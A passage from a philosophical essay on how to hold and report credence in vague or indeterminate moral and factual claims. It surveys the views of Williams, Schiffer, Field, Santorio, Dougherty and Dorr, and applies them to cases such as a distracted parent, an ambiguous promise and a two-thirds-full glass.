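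Williams raises an objection in *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival* to the simpler view that one should have middling credence in everything indeterminate. Suppose two borderline patches of colour look exactly alike, and it is indeterminate whether the first is red and the second is not. On the simpler view, one should be about half confident that the line between red and not-red runs between them. But the sorites paradox is puzzling because such a claim seems absurd. Degrees of determinacy reduce the problem. Only one of the ten sharpenings puts Darryl's limit at exactly 30 seconds, so the parent gives that a credence of 0.1, and with finer divisions she would give it less. She must still be certain that there is a last permissible second, since this is true on every sharpening.

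One must also decide how much weight to give each sharpening. If there are finitely many, one can give them equal weight. If there are infinitely many, Williams suggests that they might be weighted by how well they fit whatever fixes the word's meaning, but he expects any such scheme to be controversial. Giving more weight to strict sharpenings would lower the parent's credence even if she learned nothing new about the case.

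The view also has an odd consequence for claims that mention their own indeterminacy. If "30 seconds is permissible" is determinate to degree 0.5, then so is "30 seconds is permissible, and this is determinate only to degree 0.5". The parent should therefore be half confident in the second claim, which sounds self-defeating, though she could never rationally be certain of it.

*Classicism and Indeterminacy* (Williams 2011) describes a rival view that keeps the sharpenings but rules out averaging over them. On this view, one sharpening is correct, but it is indeterminate which. On sharpenings that make the 30 seconds permissible, a fully informed person should be certain that it is permissible, and on the others she should be certain that it is not. A credence of 0.5 is therefore wrong on every sharpening, which makes it determinately wrong for her.

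Williams works this out for a colour patch hidden in a bag, which is equally likely to be clearly red or borderline. One's credence that it is red should be 1 on some sharpenings of "red" and 0.5 on the others, so 0.75 is determinately wrong. But an epistemicist who thought the borderline patch equally likely to be red or not would recommend exactly 0.75. So even people who accept classical logic and bivalence disagree about whether middling confidence is the right response to a borderline case.

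### Ambivalence instead of uncertainty

Stephen Schiffer, in *The Things We Mean*, proposes that borderline cases call for a different kind of partial belief from the ordinary kind, which expresses uncertainty. Vagueness-related partial belief expresses ambivalence, in that the parent feels pulled towards both verdicts without thinking that one of them is determinately correct.

Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, lists several of Schiffer's contrasts between ordinary and vagueness-related partial belief. Someone who partly believes in the ordinary way that she left her glasses at the office lacks information, and thinks it fairly likely that the glasses are there. She would have such beliefs even if her language were perfectly precise. If she watches soldiers march past in order of decreasing height, she gradually becomes less confident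 that the man in front of her is tall, though she sees him perfectly well. She would be making a kind of conceptual mistake if she said that he was less *likely* to be tall than the men before him, but she could sensibly say that he was less likely to be over five feet ten.

If there are two kinds of partial belief, they should follow different rules. MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, illustrates this with two fair coins that are about to be tossed. We believe to degree 0.5 that coin A will land heads and to degree 0.5 that coin B will land tails. The tosses are independent, so we should believe to degree 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that both will happen.

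Now suppose we inspect the coins and find that A is a borderline case of "shiny" and B a borderline case of "old". We half-believe that A is shiny and half-believe that B is old. If the two claims are independent, probability theory again gives 0.25 as our credence that A is shiny and B is old, but MacFarlane thinks it would not be irrational to half-believe the conjunction.

The contrast grows with the number of claims. If ten independent claims each have a probability of 0.5, the probability that all ten are true is less than 0.001. Yet someone who thinks Harry is a borderline case of "bald", "thin" and "nice" seems free to be about as confident that he is all three as that he is bald.

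Wright thinks this would be a serious new objection to epistemicism if Schiffer is right. On the epistemicist's view, "Tom is fat" and "Tom weighs more than 220 pounds" are both claims about determinate matters we cannot settle. So our confidence in "Tom is fat and bald" should drop just as it does for the corresponding claim about pounds and hairs. An epistemicist could reply that people also overrate conjunctions of ordinary uncertain claims, so their higher confidence in "Tom is fat and bald" may be a mistake. The objection therefore depends on whether that higher confidence still seems reasonable after careful thought.

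The degree-of-determinacy view has the same problem, because degrees of determinacy obey the same formal laws as probabilities. If any sharpening of "shiny" can be combined with any sharpening of "old", then "A is shiny and B is old" is true on only a quarter of the combinations. One could raise this to a half by linking the sharpenings, so that each one that counts A as shiny also counts B as old. But then "A is shiny and B is not old" would have a degree of 0, which is just as hard to accept.

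#### What rules does ambivalence follow?

When someone is certain that a claim is indeterminate, Schiffer uses rules from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz to set their degrees of belief. The degree of belief in not-*p* is 1 minus the degree in *p*. A conjunction gets the lower of the two degrees, and a disjunction gets the higher. These rules give 0.5 to "shiny and old", as desired. But they also give 0.5 to "Harry is bald and Harry is not bald", and only 0.5 to "Harry is bald or Harry is not bald".

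MacFarlane adapts a worse case from Rosanna Keefe. Tek and Tim are both borderline tall, and Tek is taller. We believe that Tek is tall to degree 0.5 and that Tim is tall to degree 0.4. "Tek is not tall" therefore gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as "Tek is tall". By the rule for conjunctions, "Tim is tall and Tek is tall" gets 0.4, and so does "Tim is tall and Tek is not tall". But the second conjunction cannot be true, because Tek is taller than Tim.

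The same problem arises with Darryl. Under Schiffer's rules, a parent who believes to degree 0.5 that he may look away for 30 seconds, and to degree 0.4 that he may look away for 31, would have to believe to degree 0.4 that he may look away for 31 seconds but not for 30. The view based on sharpenings gives this combination 0, since no sharpening permits 31 seconds and forbids 30. Schiffer's rules ignore how two claims are connected. This is harmless with "shiny" and "old", which have no obvious connection, but it is a serious fault when the claims lie on the same scale. In *Undead argument*, Smith (2017) defends fuzzy theories of truth, which use similar rules, against objections of this kind, and argues that philosophers keep repeating the objections after others have answered them.

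MacFarlane also finds a problem in how Schiffer combines the two kinds of belief. Someone who doesn't know how many hairs Frank has may have both an ordinary and a vagueness-related partial belief that he is bald. Schiffer's basic law is that the degrees of both kinds of belief in *p* and both kinds in not-*p* must together sum to 1.

MacFarlane's counterexample uses two independent claims, that Frank is bald and that Mary is tall. The table shows the degrees of belief in each claim, and the last column shows the degrees of belief that Schiffer's rules give for their conjunction.

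| | Frank is bald | Mary is tall | Frank is bald and Mary is tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary belief that it is so | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary belief that it is not so | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Vagueness-related belief that it is so | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Vagueness-related belief that it is not so | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Degrees of ordinary belief multiply, so the first figure in the last column is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The ordinary belief that at least one of the claims is false is 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.06 = 0.44. The vagueness-related figures are 0.26, the lower of 0.39 and 0.26, and 0.21, the higher of 0.21 and 0.14. The four figures should sum to 1, but they sum to 0.97. Schiffer distinguishes the two kinds of belief by the rules they follow, so the distinction remains incomplete until somebody finds rules that work. MacFarlane still finds the basic idea compelling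 and hopes that others will develop it.

Field objects to positing two kinds of partial belief with separate laws, neither of which is a special case of the other. Field's own model has only one kind, which follows the ordinary laws of probability wherever a person is sure that the matter is determinate.

Wright doubts Schiffer's further claim that borderline cases can be *defined* by the attitudes people take to them. Someone might have a vagueness-related belief that it will snow tomorrow because of a neurological disorder, and that would not make it indeterminate whether it will snow. Schiffer therefore requires that the person's concept, such as "tall", produce the ambivalence. But then, Wright argues, the concept explains the vagueness, and the ambivalence is only an effect of it. So even if Schiffer is right that ambivalence is a distinct attitude, being ambivalent about a claim does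 not guarantee that the claim is indeterminate.

The attitude may not be specific to vagueness either. Wright discusses Schiffer's invented word "schmadult", which applies to everyone who has reached a specified age, does not apply to anyone below a lower age, and is undefined for people in between. If we define "schmall" for heights in the same incomplete way and consider someone who falls in both gaps, our confidence that he is a schmadult and schmall seems no lower than our confidence in either claim alone. So when our confidence in a conjunction is not the product of our confidence in each part, that may be a sign of an incomplete definition.

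The consequences for morality depend heavily on how many moral claims one takes to be indeterminate. MacFarlane reports that Schiffer thinks no moral proposition is determinately true, not even that torturing children for fun is wrong. One can accept Schiffer's account of partial belief without accepting this.

### How the four answers differ

The following table applies the four answers to Darryl. Each cell gives the credence that his diversion was permissible, followed by the credence that it was not. The epistemicist is assumed to have no reason to favour either side at 30 seconds.

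| | Certainly 30 seconds | 5 seconds or four minutes, equally likely | 5 or 30 seconds, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probability | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| Field | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 |
| Degree of determinacy | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| Schiffer | 0.5, 0.5 (vagueness-related) | 0.5, 0.5 (ordinary) | 0.5, 0 (ordinary) and 0.25, 0.25 (vagueness-related) |

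Only Field's answer gives different figures for the borderline case in the first column and the factual ignorance in the second. Schiffer distinguishes the two cases by the kind of belief, and the other two answers give the same figures for both.

### A proof that half confidence is irrational

Most philosophers prefer some form of middling confidence to rejectionism, but Santorio and Williams show that rejectionism is hard to avoid. Their proof begins with the principle, which they call Certainty, that a rational person who is certain that *p* is also certain that *p* is determinate. Someone certain that Frida is tall should be willing to bet on it at any odds, and it would be strange to do so while suspecting that Frida is not determinately tall. The principle seems neutral because it is compatible with half confidence, suspended judgment and rejection, and excludes only full belief in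 a claim that one suspects is not determinate.

The proof uses conditional credence. Cr(*q* | *p*) is the credence a rational person would have in *q* after learning *p* with certainty and nothing else. The proof also requires three further assumptions.

- **Identity:** Cr(*p* | *p*) = 1. After learning *p*, one is certain of *p*.
- **Bound:** if Cr(*q* | *p*) = 1, then Cr(*q*) is at least as high as Cr(*p*). If learning *p* would make one certain of *q*, one should already be at least as confident in *q* as in *p*.
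- **Closure:** if a rational person learns something to which she gave some credence, her new credences are rational too.

Take any rational person and any claim *p* to which she gives some credence.

1. Cr(*p* | *p*) = 1, by Identity.
2. If Cr(*p* | *p*) = 1, then Cr(*Dp* | *p*) = 1. Closure makes her credences after learning *p* rational, so Certainty applies to them.
3. Therefore Cr(*Dp* | *p*) = 1, from lines 1 and 2.
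4. Therefore Cr(*Dp*) is at least as high as Cr(*p*), from line 3 and Bound.

Line 4 also holds if her credence in *p* is 0, since credences can't be lower than 0. Now suppose she is certain that *p* is indeterminate. If *p* is indeterminate, *Dp* is false, so Cr(*Dp*) = 0. By line 4, Cr(*p*) = 0. The same reasoning gives Cr(not-*p*) = 0, and the result is rejectionism.

The parent with a credence of 0.5 in "30 seconds is permissible" has a credence of 0 in "30 seconds is determinately permissible". Suppose she learns that 30 seconds is permissible. By the usual rule, her new credence that it is determinately permissible is her old credence in both claims together divided by her old credence in the first, which is 0 ÷ 0.5 = 0. She is now certain that the diversion is permissible and certain that it is not determinately permissible, which violates Certainty.

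People who think that to be true is to be true on every sharpening can reach rejectionism by a shorter argument. In *Degree supervaluational logic*, Williams starts from the principle that one should not be less confident in the conclusion of a valid argument than in its premise. If truth is truth on every sharpening, then *Dp* is true whenever *p* is, so the argument from *p* to *Dp* is valid. Someone who gives *Dp* no credence must then give *p* none. One can avoid this conclusion by adopting a different account of truth or validity, but the proof by Santorio and Williams assumes nothing about either.

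### Five ways to respond

The proof is valid, so anyone who does not accept rejectionism has to reject at least one of Certainty, Identity, Bound and Closure.

Field accepts that one should give no credence to a claim one is certain is indeterminate. Field's model satisfies all the assumptions, and in it the credence in *p* always equals the credence in *Dp*, the claim that *p* is determinately true. Anyone who takes this position must either say that people should give no credence to claims about trains or coin tosses if these are indeterminate, or explain why borderline cases are different.

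Giving up Identity seems hopeless, because Identity follows from two principles that are very hard to doubt. Every claim entails itself, and someone who learns a claim should be certain of what it entails.

Bound follows from two premises. The first is the usual formula for conditional credence, which defines Cr(*q* | *p*) as the credence in "*p* and *q*" divided by the credence in *p*. The second is the rule that credence in a conjunction should never exceed credence in either of its parts. The second premise seems safe, so anyone who rejects Bound must reject the formula. They could say that the formula describes learning correctly only when the claim learned is perfectly determinate, meaning that the claim and "Determinately, the claim is true" hold in exactly the same possibilities. Santorio and Williams report a result by Mike Caie which implies that this restriction is consistent with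 the rest of standard probability theory. However, the restriction still lacks a philosophical explanation of why learning should work differently for other claims.

One can reject Closure by holding that nobody can learn an indeterminate claim as their total evidence. Caie shows that, on standard assumptions, Certainty is equivalent to the thesis that people can learn only perfectly determinate claims. Epistemicists have a natural reason to restrict learning, because they think no human could find out the answer in a borderline case. Their opponents deny that "determinately" has anything to do with what people can find out, so they need another reason.

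This restriction seems plausible in the most central borderline cases. If a perfectly reliable adviser told the parent that 30 seconds was permissible, she would probably conclude that the matter was determinate after all. The restriction is harder to accept in general. If a witness reports that Darryl looked away "briefly", the parent seems to learn something vague. Santorio and Williams cite the philosopher Andrew Bacon, who argues that much of what we learn from perception and testimony is inexact and possibly vague. They also construct a version of the proof in which the person becomes only nearly certain of *p*. To avoid its conclusion, one would have to say that people cannot come close to learning vague claims either.

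The remaining option is to reject Certainty, and higher-order vagueness gives a reason to do so. If a rose is close to the borderline cases, someone may be certain that it is red while slightly doubting that it is determinately red. Santorio and Williams reply with two weaker principles.

Under one of these principles, a person who is certain that *p* need only be nearly certain that *p* is determinate. The proof then shows that someone who is sure that *p* is indeterminate must give it a credence near 0, which still rules out 0.5. The other principle requires only certainty that *p* is weakly determinate, for example true on at least three quarters of the sharpenings. The proof then applies only to central cases, where neither *p* nor its negation reaches that level. The claim about the parent's 30 seconds is true on half of the sharpenings, so the proof still applies to it, and this is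 the case where 0.5 seemed most appropriate.

They also argue for Certainty from a weaker premise, that a person who is certain that *p* is not determinate should not be certain that *p*. If she gives some credence to a possibility in which *p* is not determinate, she should not be fully confident in *p* given that possibility. But being fully confident in *p* means being fully confident in it given every possibility she takes seriously. So if she has any doubt about whether *p* is determinate, she should not be certain that *p*. This argument leaves out higher-order vagueness, so it is stronger for train journeys than for Darryl.

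In an earlier draft, Santorio and Williams (2019) give a second argument, based on assertion. Several theorists hold that one may assert only what is determinately true. If someone certain that *p* should also be certain that *p* is assertable, Certainty follows. Anyone who rejects Certainty must therefore also explain why one may assert something one suspects is indeterminate.

Defenders of the degree-of-determinacy view have most reason to reject Closure or the usual formula. On that view, a person can be certain of a claim only if it is true on every sharpening in every possibility she takes seriously, so Certainty holds, at least when higher-order vagueness is set aside. The problem is that when the parent learned that 30 seconds was permissible, applying the usual rule meant discarding the sharpenings on which it was not permissible, even though her view of which sharpenings were admissible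 stayed the same. A defender of half confidence can reasonably say that this is not how one learns a moral claim, but must then explain how people do learn vague claims, and nobody has yet given a generally accepted explanation.

### Can 50% ever signal indeterminacy?

The proof shows that anyone who is half confident in a borderline claim takes on commitments about how people learn from evidence, well beyond borderline cases. It does not show that half confidence is irrational, since each of its assumptions can be challenged. If the commitments are acceptable, a credence of 0.5 can be the right response to a claim one knows to be indeterminate.

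A confidence of 50% does not show that a claim is indeterminate, even if 50% is the right response to indeterminacy, because factual ignorance can also justify that figure. On Field's view, 50% cannot express the conviction that there is no answer, because someone with that conviction gives 0 to both the claim and its negation.

A second credence can separate the cases, but the theories disagree about which one is needed. On Field's view, it is the credence in the negation. On the degree-of-determinacy view, the credence in the negation is always 1 minus the first credence, so it adds no information, and one needs the credence that the act is *determinately* permissible. For the parent at 30 seconds, this is 0. For the diversion that lasted either 5 seconds or four minutes, it is 0.5, the same as her credence that the act was permissible.

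## Does the difference change what one should do?

Someone who asks for moral advice and hears "It's 50% likely to be permissible" has to decide whether to act, abstain or keep looking for an answer. The sensible choice depends on whether an answer exists.

Suppose an act is worth +10 if it is right and −10 if it is wrong, and abstaining is worth 0. At a credence of 0.5 that the act is right, acting has an expected value of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −10) = 0, the same as abstaining. Someone who could learn the answer first would act only if the act was right, which has an expected value of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5. Learning the answer is therefore worth 5, so it makes sense to spend time, money or effort on it if they are worth less than 5 in total.

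Decision analysts use this method for empirical questions, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) extend it to moral ones in *Moral Uncertainty*. In one example, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give either to malaria prevention or to a campaign to free hens from cages. She is 99% sure that freeing hens has no value, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it has enough value for the campaign to do 38 times as much good as malaria prevention. Given these credences, she should choose malaria prevention, but she should be willing to spend up to $3.7 million to learn for certain whether freeing hens has that value.

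Reliable but fallible advice is worth less than certainty. In the first example, an adviser who is right nine times out of ten would be worth 4 instead of 5. The value also depends on how unsure one is to begin with. A certain answer is worth most when one's credence that the act is right is 0.5. At 0.9 it is worth only 1, because one would probably act the same way after hearing it.

MacAskill and colleagues point out that, peace of mind aside, information has value only if it might change what one does. If one knows that a question has no answer, further inquiry into it is worthless. So a reported 50% could mean that learning the answer would be as valuable as it could ever be, or that there is no answer to find.

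An epistemicist thinks there is still an answer, and that knowing it would be worth 5, but that no human can learn it. Human inquiry into a known borderline case is therefore worthless on this view too. The two views differ if a superhuman being offers to reveal the answer, since only an epistemicist would value the offer. They may also differ over how to act without the answer. If the act were worth −30 when wrong, an epistemicist would calculate an expected value of −10 and abstain. Someone who thinks that nothing settles whether the act is right needs a further argument for weighing the two values as if they were the possible results of a gamble.

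### The promise to Mary

Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, adapts a case from the philosophers Michael Smith and Frank Jackson. A voter may have promised, after drinking, to vote for Mary in an election, and has since learned that Fred's policies are much better. In the original case, she cannot remember whether she promised. In Williams's version, she remembers every word, but her words were ambiguous, and she was neither clearly too drunk to make a promise nor clearly sober enough. If people must always keep their promises, she ought to vote for Mary if and only if she promised, but knowing this doesn't help her decide in either version.

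In the original case she can ask the other guests what she said, but in the new version they have nothing to tell her. Williams observes that wondering, hoping and gathering evidence all seem out of place when one knows there is no fact to discover. But she still has to vote, and Williams considers three kinds of theory about how she should.

One option is to treat the doubt as ordinary uncertainty, which requires no new theory of action. Dunaway (2017), in *Ethical Vagueness and Practical Reasoning*, is attracted to the view that people should maximise expected moral value in vague cases, but adds that what they should then do depends on which theory of vagueness is true.

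Even if the doubt is ordinary uncertainty, it matters whether it is factual or moral. Suppose an outcome is a borderline case of having some feature, and is worth 1 if it has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The alternative is certainly worth 0.8. If the doubt is factual and evenly balanced, the outcome has an expected value of 0.5, and one should choose the alternative. MacAskill and colleagues would average over moral doubt in the same way, but Williams thinks doubt about what is valuable should play no part in the calculation. On this view, if the doubt is moral, the outcome is worth either 1 or 0, and one cannot know whether it is better than the alternative. Williams leans towards calling the doubt factual but knows of no compelling argument either way.

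Treating indeterminacy as uncertainty at all also faces objections. If being torn between two charities meant that their expected values were tied, an extra penny for one of them would settle the choice, but it doesn't. Epistemicism, the best-known theory that would justify the treatment, has trouble with words like "permissible", whose meaning seems not to shift with usage. Williams therefore prefers a version from Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron, who hold that the world itself can be unsettled and that people may still be uncertain about it in the ordinary way, for example about whether floods will stop tomorrow's trains. This makes the view harder to distinguish from epistemicism, because one common way to separate them is to say that indeterminacy calls for a different attitude from ordinary uncertainty.

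Another kind of theory revises the logic or the theory of truth. If it is neither true nor false that the voter promised, a duty not to break promises differs from a duty not to make it *true* that one has broken a promise. The second duty allows her to vote for Fred. This removes some hard choices but not all, because "permissible" also has borderline cases.

For those cases, someone who believes in such gaps could say that an act is allowed unless it is true that it is wrong. But suppose a person has promised to bring something blue and can bring either a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. This rule allows both, although surely the person should bring the spoon. A theory on which truth comes in degrees handles the example better, because it can include a rule to choose the option that is permissible to the highest degree.

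That advice would be bad under ignorance. Jill, a physician, should give her patient drug A, which brings partial relief, because one of the other two drugs would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and she doesn't know which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns 100 to a complete cure, 90 to partial relief and −100 to death, so drug A has an expected value of 90 and each of the others 0. If Jill instead chose the drug most likely to be the best, she would reject drug A, which is certain not to be the best, for one with a 50% chance of being the best and a 50% chance of killing her patient.

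Under the theory that Williams has developed most fully, the voter must make up her mind. It is indeterminate whether she promised, so it is indeterminate which vote is right, and she may cast either. But she has to judge whether words like hers count as a promise, rather than pick a candidate arbitrarily. She also has to keep to that judgment on later occasions, because switching back and forth could leave her worse off on every way of settling the question. Whichever way she votes, nobody can say that she did wrong without taking a side on whether she promised, which is indeterminate.

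Her choice may still leave her uneasy, since she could just as easily have judged the other way. Williams thinks this unease is a fair reaction to reaching a verdict by an unreliable process. It also explains why a conscientious person brings the blue spoon, which is the only reliable way to keep that promise.

### Is it reasonable to hedge?

In *Decision making under indeterminacy*, Williams describes two machines to show how far this theory departs from ordinary decision-making. Alpha cares only about himself. He is about to enter one of the machines, and a person called Omega will come out. He can pay a small sum now to make Omega rich. In one machine, Alpha has a 50% chance of surviving as Omega. In the other, it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha.

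| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Keep the money | +10 | −90 |

With the first machine, investing has an expected value of 0 and keeping the money has an expected value of −40, so Alpha should invest. With the second, Williams thinks either choice is permissible, and that if Alpha faced the choice afresh many times, he could reasonably invest on some occasions and not on others. Epistemicists would treat both machines alike.

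Bales (2017), in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, argues that a rule like this permits too much. Alice, who is about to enter the second machine, can arrange for the person who comes out to get $20,000, to get $1, or to watch her brother receive $100,000. She would like the last option best if she were the one watching and least if she were not, so no option is best on both sharpenings. If she does not survive, she doesn't care how much money the person who comes out gets, so $1 and $20,000 tie for best. The rule therefore permits her to choose $1, which is absurd, because $20,000 is better if she survives and no worse if she doesn't. The obvious repair is to forbid any option if another is at least as good on every sharpening and better on at least one.

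Bales leaves open whether one may choose an option that is second best on every sharpening. Staying at home might be such an option for the voter. If she promised, it breaks the promise but at least does not help Mary's opponent. If she did not, it forgoes a vote for Fred but at least does not help Mary. This could be a sensible hedge under ignorance, like drug A. Under indeterminacy, however, staying at home is wrong however one settles what counts as a promise, so it is impermissible on Williams's theory.

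One rule that allows hedging is to add up each option's values across all the sharpenings and choose the option with the highest total. Under this rule, Alpha should invest in both machines, because the result is the same as if the sharpenings were treated as equally likely possibilities. So anyone who hedges against indeterminacy in this way acts as if it were ignorance.

### When neighbours can settle the matter

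Making up one's mind is harder to defend to other people when the choice affects them. Dougherty (2016), in *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention*, imagines a neighbourhood with no norm about when noisy parties must end. Noise is plainly permissible at 8pm and plainly impermissible at 3am, and 11.30pm is a borderline case. A host who carries on until 11.30pm cannot give the neighbours a reason for stopping then rather than earlier. Afterwards, the neighbours are caught between tolerating the party and resenting it.

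The residents can solve this by agreeing unanimously that parties may go on until midnight. People can release others from obligations owed to them and take on new ones. By agreeing, the residents give up their complaints about noise before midnight and bind themselves to stop then.

Dougherty argues that a convention can do the same without a meeting. Jones happens to end a party at midnight, Smith copies Jones a week later, and a pattern forms. If the neighbours merely put up with it, nothing changes morally. But once they all accept midnight as the way things are done, and everyone knows this, parties until midnight are determinately permissible.

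A convention like this creates a moral fact rather than discovering one. If the question of whether last month's party went on too late already had an answer that nobody knew, the new rule would not reveal it. If it is wrong for a state to execute murderers and people don't know this, agreeing to permit executions will not make them right.

Conventions also have limited power to resolve indeterminacy. According to Dougherty, an unjust convention may settle nothing, and a majority cannot waive the complaints of a minority that openly objects, unless the minority accepts majority rule in such matters. A convention can make an act permissible only if the indeterminacy comes from claims that competent people can waive. No convention can therefore make it permissible to abort a foetus that is a borderline case of a person, though people could bind themselves not to do so.

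Darryl's two-year-old cannot give up her claim to be looked after either, which helps explain why a city council's 30-second rule would not settle his case. But parents could agree never to look away for more than 15 seconds, and then looking away for 30 would be determinately wrong for them.

### Experts and umpires

Whether to defer to someone else also depends on whether the question has an answer. Under ignorance, one should look for someone more likely to know it. The voter who has forgotten what she said can ask a sober guest, and someone torn between two moral theories can ask someone who has studied both. Under indeterminacy, nobody is better placed to know, but people may still want someone else to decide. That person has to be fair but does not have to know more than they do.

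Tossing a coin can also keep a decision impartial. Dougherty suggests people prefer coins to arbitrary human choices because everyone can see that a coin is unbiased, whereas a host who "arbitrarily" decides to carry on until 11.30pm may be favouring herself. But tossing a coin when one is ignorant of the right answer would mean ignoring any evidence one has or could get.

Bias can also affect the judgment that a question has no answer. A host who is enjoying the party has a motive to think the hour is borderline when it is plainly too late. Dougherty notes that this bias adds to the doubt that higher-order vagueness already causes.

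### A promise half remembered

A decision can involve both ignorance and indeterminacy, and Williams acknowledges that separate theories of each will not be enough. Suppose the voter remembers only part of the evening, but one of the guests has a recording of it. She thinks there is a 25% chance that she plainly promised to vote for Mary, a 25% chance that she never mentioned the election, and a 50% chance that what she said was a borderline case of a promise. Voting for Fred is worth +10 if she did not promise and −10 if she did, and voting for Mary is worth 0.

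| | If the borderline words count as a promise | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she promised | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Expected value of voting for Fred now | −5 | +5 |
| Expected value of her best choice now | 0 (Mary) | 5 (Fred) |
| Expected value of choosing after hearing the recording | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Value of the recording | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the borderline words count as a promise, after hearing the recording she will vote for Fred only if she never mentioned the election, so her expected value is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. If they do not count, she will vote for Fred unless she hears a plain promise, so her expected value is 0.75 × 10 = 7.5. In both columns the recording raises her expected value by 2.5. An epistemicist who thought the borderline words were equally likely to be a promise or not would also value the recording at 2.5.

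So she should listen to the recording if it costs her less than that. If she hears the borderline words, she has no reason to investigate further and can make up her mind. She could also ask Mary to release her from any promise she may have made. A release would free her even if she never listened to the recording, because she would no longer need to know whether she had promised.

Without the recording or a release, the two columns support different votes. In *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, Horton and Ross argue that the dominant views of choice under uncertainty about values cannot be applied to people who give some credence to indeterminate theories. They propose that an option is permissible if it maximises expected utility relative to some permissible set of preferences. If both ways of counting the borderline words correspond to permissible preferences, the voter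 may vote for either candidate.

Suppose a friend who knows all this tells her only that there is a 50% chance she promised, which is the figure the epistemicist would give (0.25 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5). But if she takes it to mean that she either plainly promised or plainly did not, she will think the recording is worth 5, twice its real value.

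## How could an answer report ignorance and indeterminacy separately?

The friend told the voter only that there was a 50% chance she had promised, and didn't say where the doubt came from. People usually make this clear in conversation. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, describes two cases in which a woman can see a glass just well enough to know that it is between 60% and 70% full. Someone who cannot see the glass asks her "Is the glass at least 65% full?" in one case and "Is the glass pretty full?" in the other. In both cases she has the same information and is reluctant to answer "yes" or "no".

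Suppose a man asks a woman whether a glass of water she can see is at least 65% full, and she can't tell by eye. "I don't know" is the right reply, and a closer look would settle the question. Even a correct guess of "yes" would mislead him into thinking that she can see better than she can or that the water is well above the 65% mark. But if he asks whether the glass is pretty full and she says "I don't know", he will wrongly conclude that she can't see it very well. Dorr suggests several better replies, including "Sort of", "It's around two-thirds full" and "It's a borderline case".

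### Reluctance without ignorance

According to Dorr's no-ignorance theory, people typically avoid both "yes" and "no" in borderline cases because they don't want to mislead, not because they are ignorant. If the woman says that the glass is pretty full, the man will expect more water than there is, and if she says that it isn't, he will expect less. Either way, he will become less confident of the truth, that it is between 60% and 70% full.

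To show how such a practice could arise, Dorr imagines two creatures, a scout who looks for fruit trees and a partner who listens. The scout can make only two sounds, a hoot for trees with more fruit and a yelp for trees with less. At first she has to make one of them at every tree, because otherwise her partner won't know that she has found one. Once he can see the trees, though not the fruit, she can also stay silent. She does this at trees with a middling amount of fruit, where either sound would mislead him. He learns to expect this, and can then infer from her silence that a tree has a middling amount, even though she may know exactly how much fruit is on it.

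This works only if she reserves silence for middling trees. If she also stayed silent whenever leaves hid the fruit, her partner could not tell whether the tree was middling or its fruit was hidden. A model that answers "It's unclear" both when it lacks facts and when a case is borderline creates the same problem for its users.

Both short answers to a question can mislead even when the question isn't borderline. Suppose a glass contains a few drops of water and someone asks whether there is water in it. A bare "yes" suggests a drinkable amount, and "no" is false. Dorr uses the conventions of language to distinguish this case from a borderline one. Dorr calls a sentence determinately true when the conventions permit it and forbid its negation, as they do for "There is water in the glass." If neither a sentence nor its negation is determinately true, the sentence is indeterminate. "The glass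 is pretty full" is indeterminate when the glass is two-thirds full, because the conventions treat it and its negation alike.

The theory fits the glass case better than it fits Darryl's. Once the man hears that the glass is about two-thirds full, he has little left to ask, but a parent who asks whether 35 seconds is too long already knows the duration and still wants a verdict. Dorr discusses a similar difficulty about exams, where the examiner can also see the glass, so no answer can mislead him about it. Dorr replies that the examiner expects candidates to answer as if they were informing somebody. If a candidate says "yes", the examiner will think she has misjudged the level or doesn't know how people use "pretty full". Similarly, a parent who hears that 35 seconds is permissible may conclude that it is well within the limit. A robust realist will say that more is at stake than the use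 of a word, but can agree that both short answers mislead.

### The objection from unknowability

Almost every writer on the subject accepts that if it is indeterminate whether *p*, no ordinary human being knows that *p*. Dorr spends most of the paper on an objection based on this principle, which leads to a contradiction when combined with the no-ignorance theory.

1. It is indeterminate whether the glass is pretty full, so the woman doesn't know that it is and doesn't know that it isn't.
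2. If it is pretty full and she doesn't know this, her ignorance helps to explain why she won't say "yes". If it isn't and she doesn't know this, her ignorance helps to explain why she won't say "no".
3. According to the no-ignorance theory, her reluctance does not come from ignorance. So it can't be that the glass is pretty full and she doesn't know it, or that it isn't and she doesn't know it.
4. From steps 1 and 3, it follows that the glass is not pretty full, and also that it is.

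Dorr keeps the theory and gives up the principle. On this view, it is indeterminate whether the glass is pretty full, and also indeterminate whether the woman knows that it is. Nobody *determinately* knows an indeterminate claim, but it doesn't follow that anyone determinately fails to know it. Dorr treats belief similarly. The woman could reasonably reply "I do and I don't" if someone asked whether she thought the glass was pretty full.

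Dorr also argues against the principle directly, starting from the law of excluded middle. People hesitate to say that a reddish-orange paint chip is "either red or orange". Dorr thinks this is because it invites the question "Which?", to which "red", "orange" and "I don't know" would all be bad answers. A scientist who has studied an alien's eyes can comfortably say that the alien's sun must be red or orange, because "I don't know which" is then a good answer. Dorr concludes that such statements are true even when they are awkward to make. If the glass either is or isn't pretty full, the principle implies that there is something here that no human being can know, which Dorr finds repugnant to common sense.

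Epistemicists accept this conclusion, so the argument won't persuade them. Others will say that when they think a claim is indeterminate, they can tell by introspection that they don't believe it. Dorr can only suggest that they look again. The advice about what to say is more likely to be right than the theory behind it, because even if there is a hidden fact about whether the glass is pretty full, "I don't know" wrongly suggests that a closer look would help.

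### Four cases and one number

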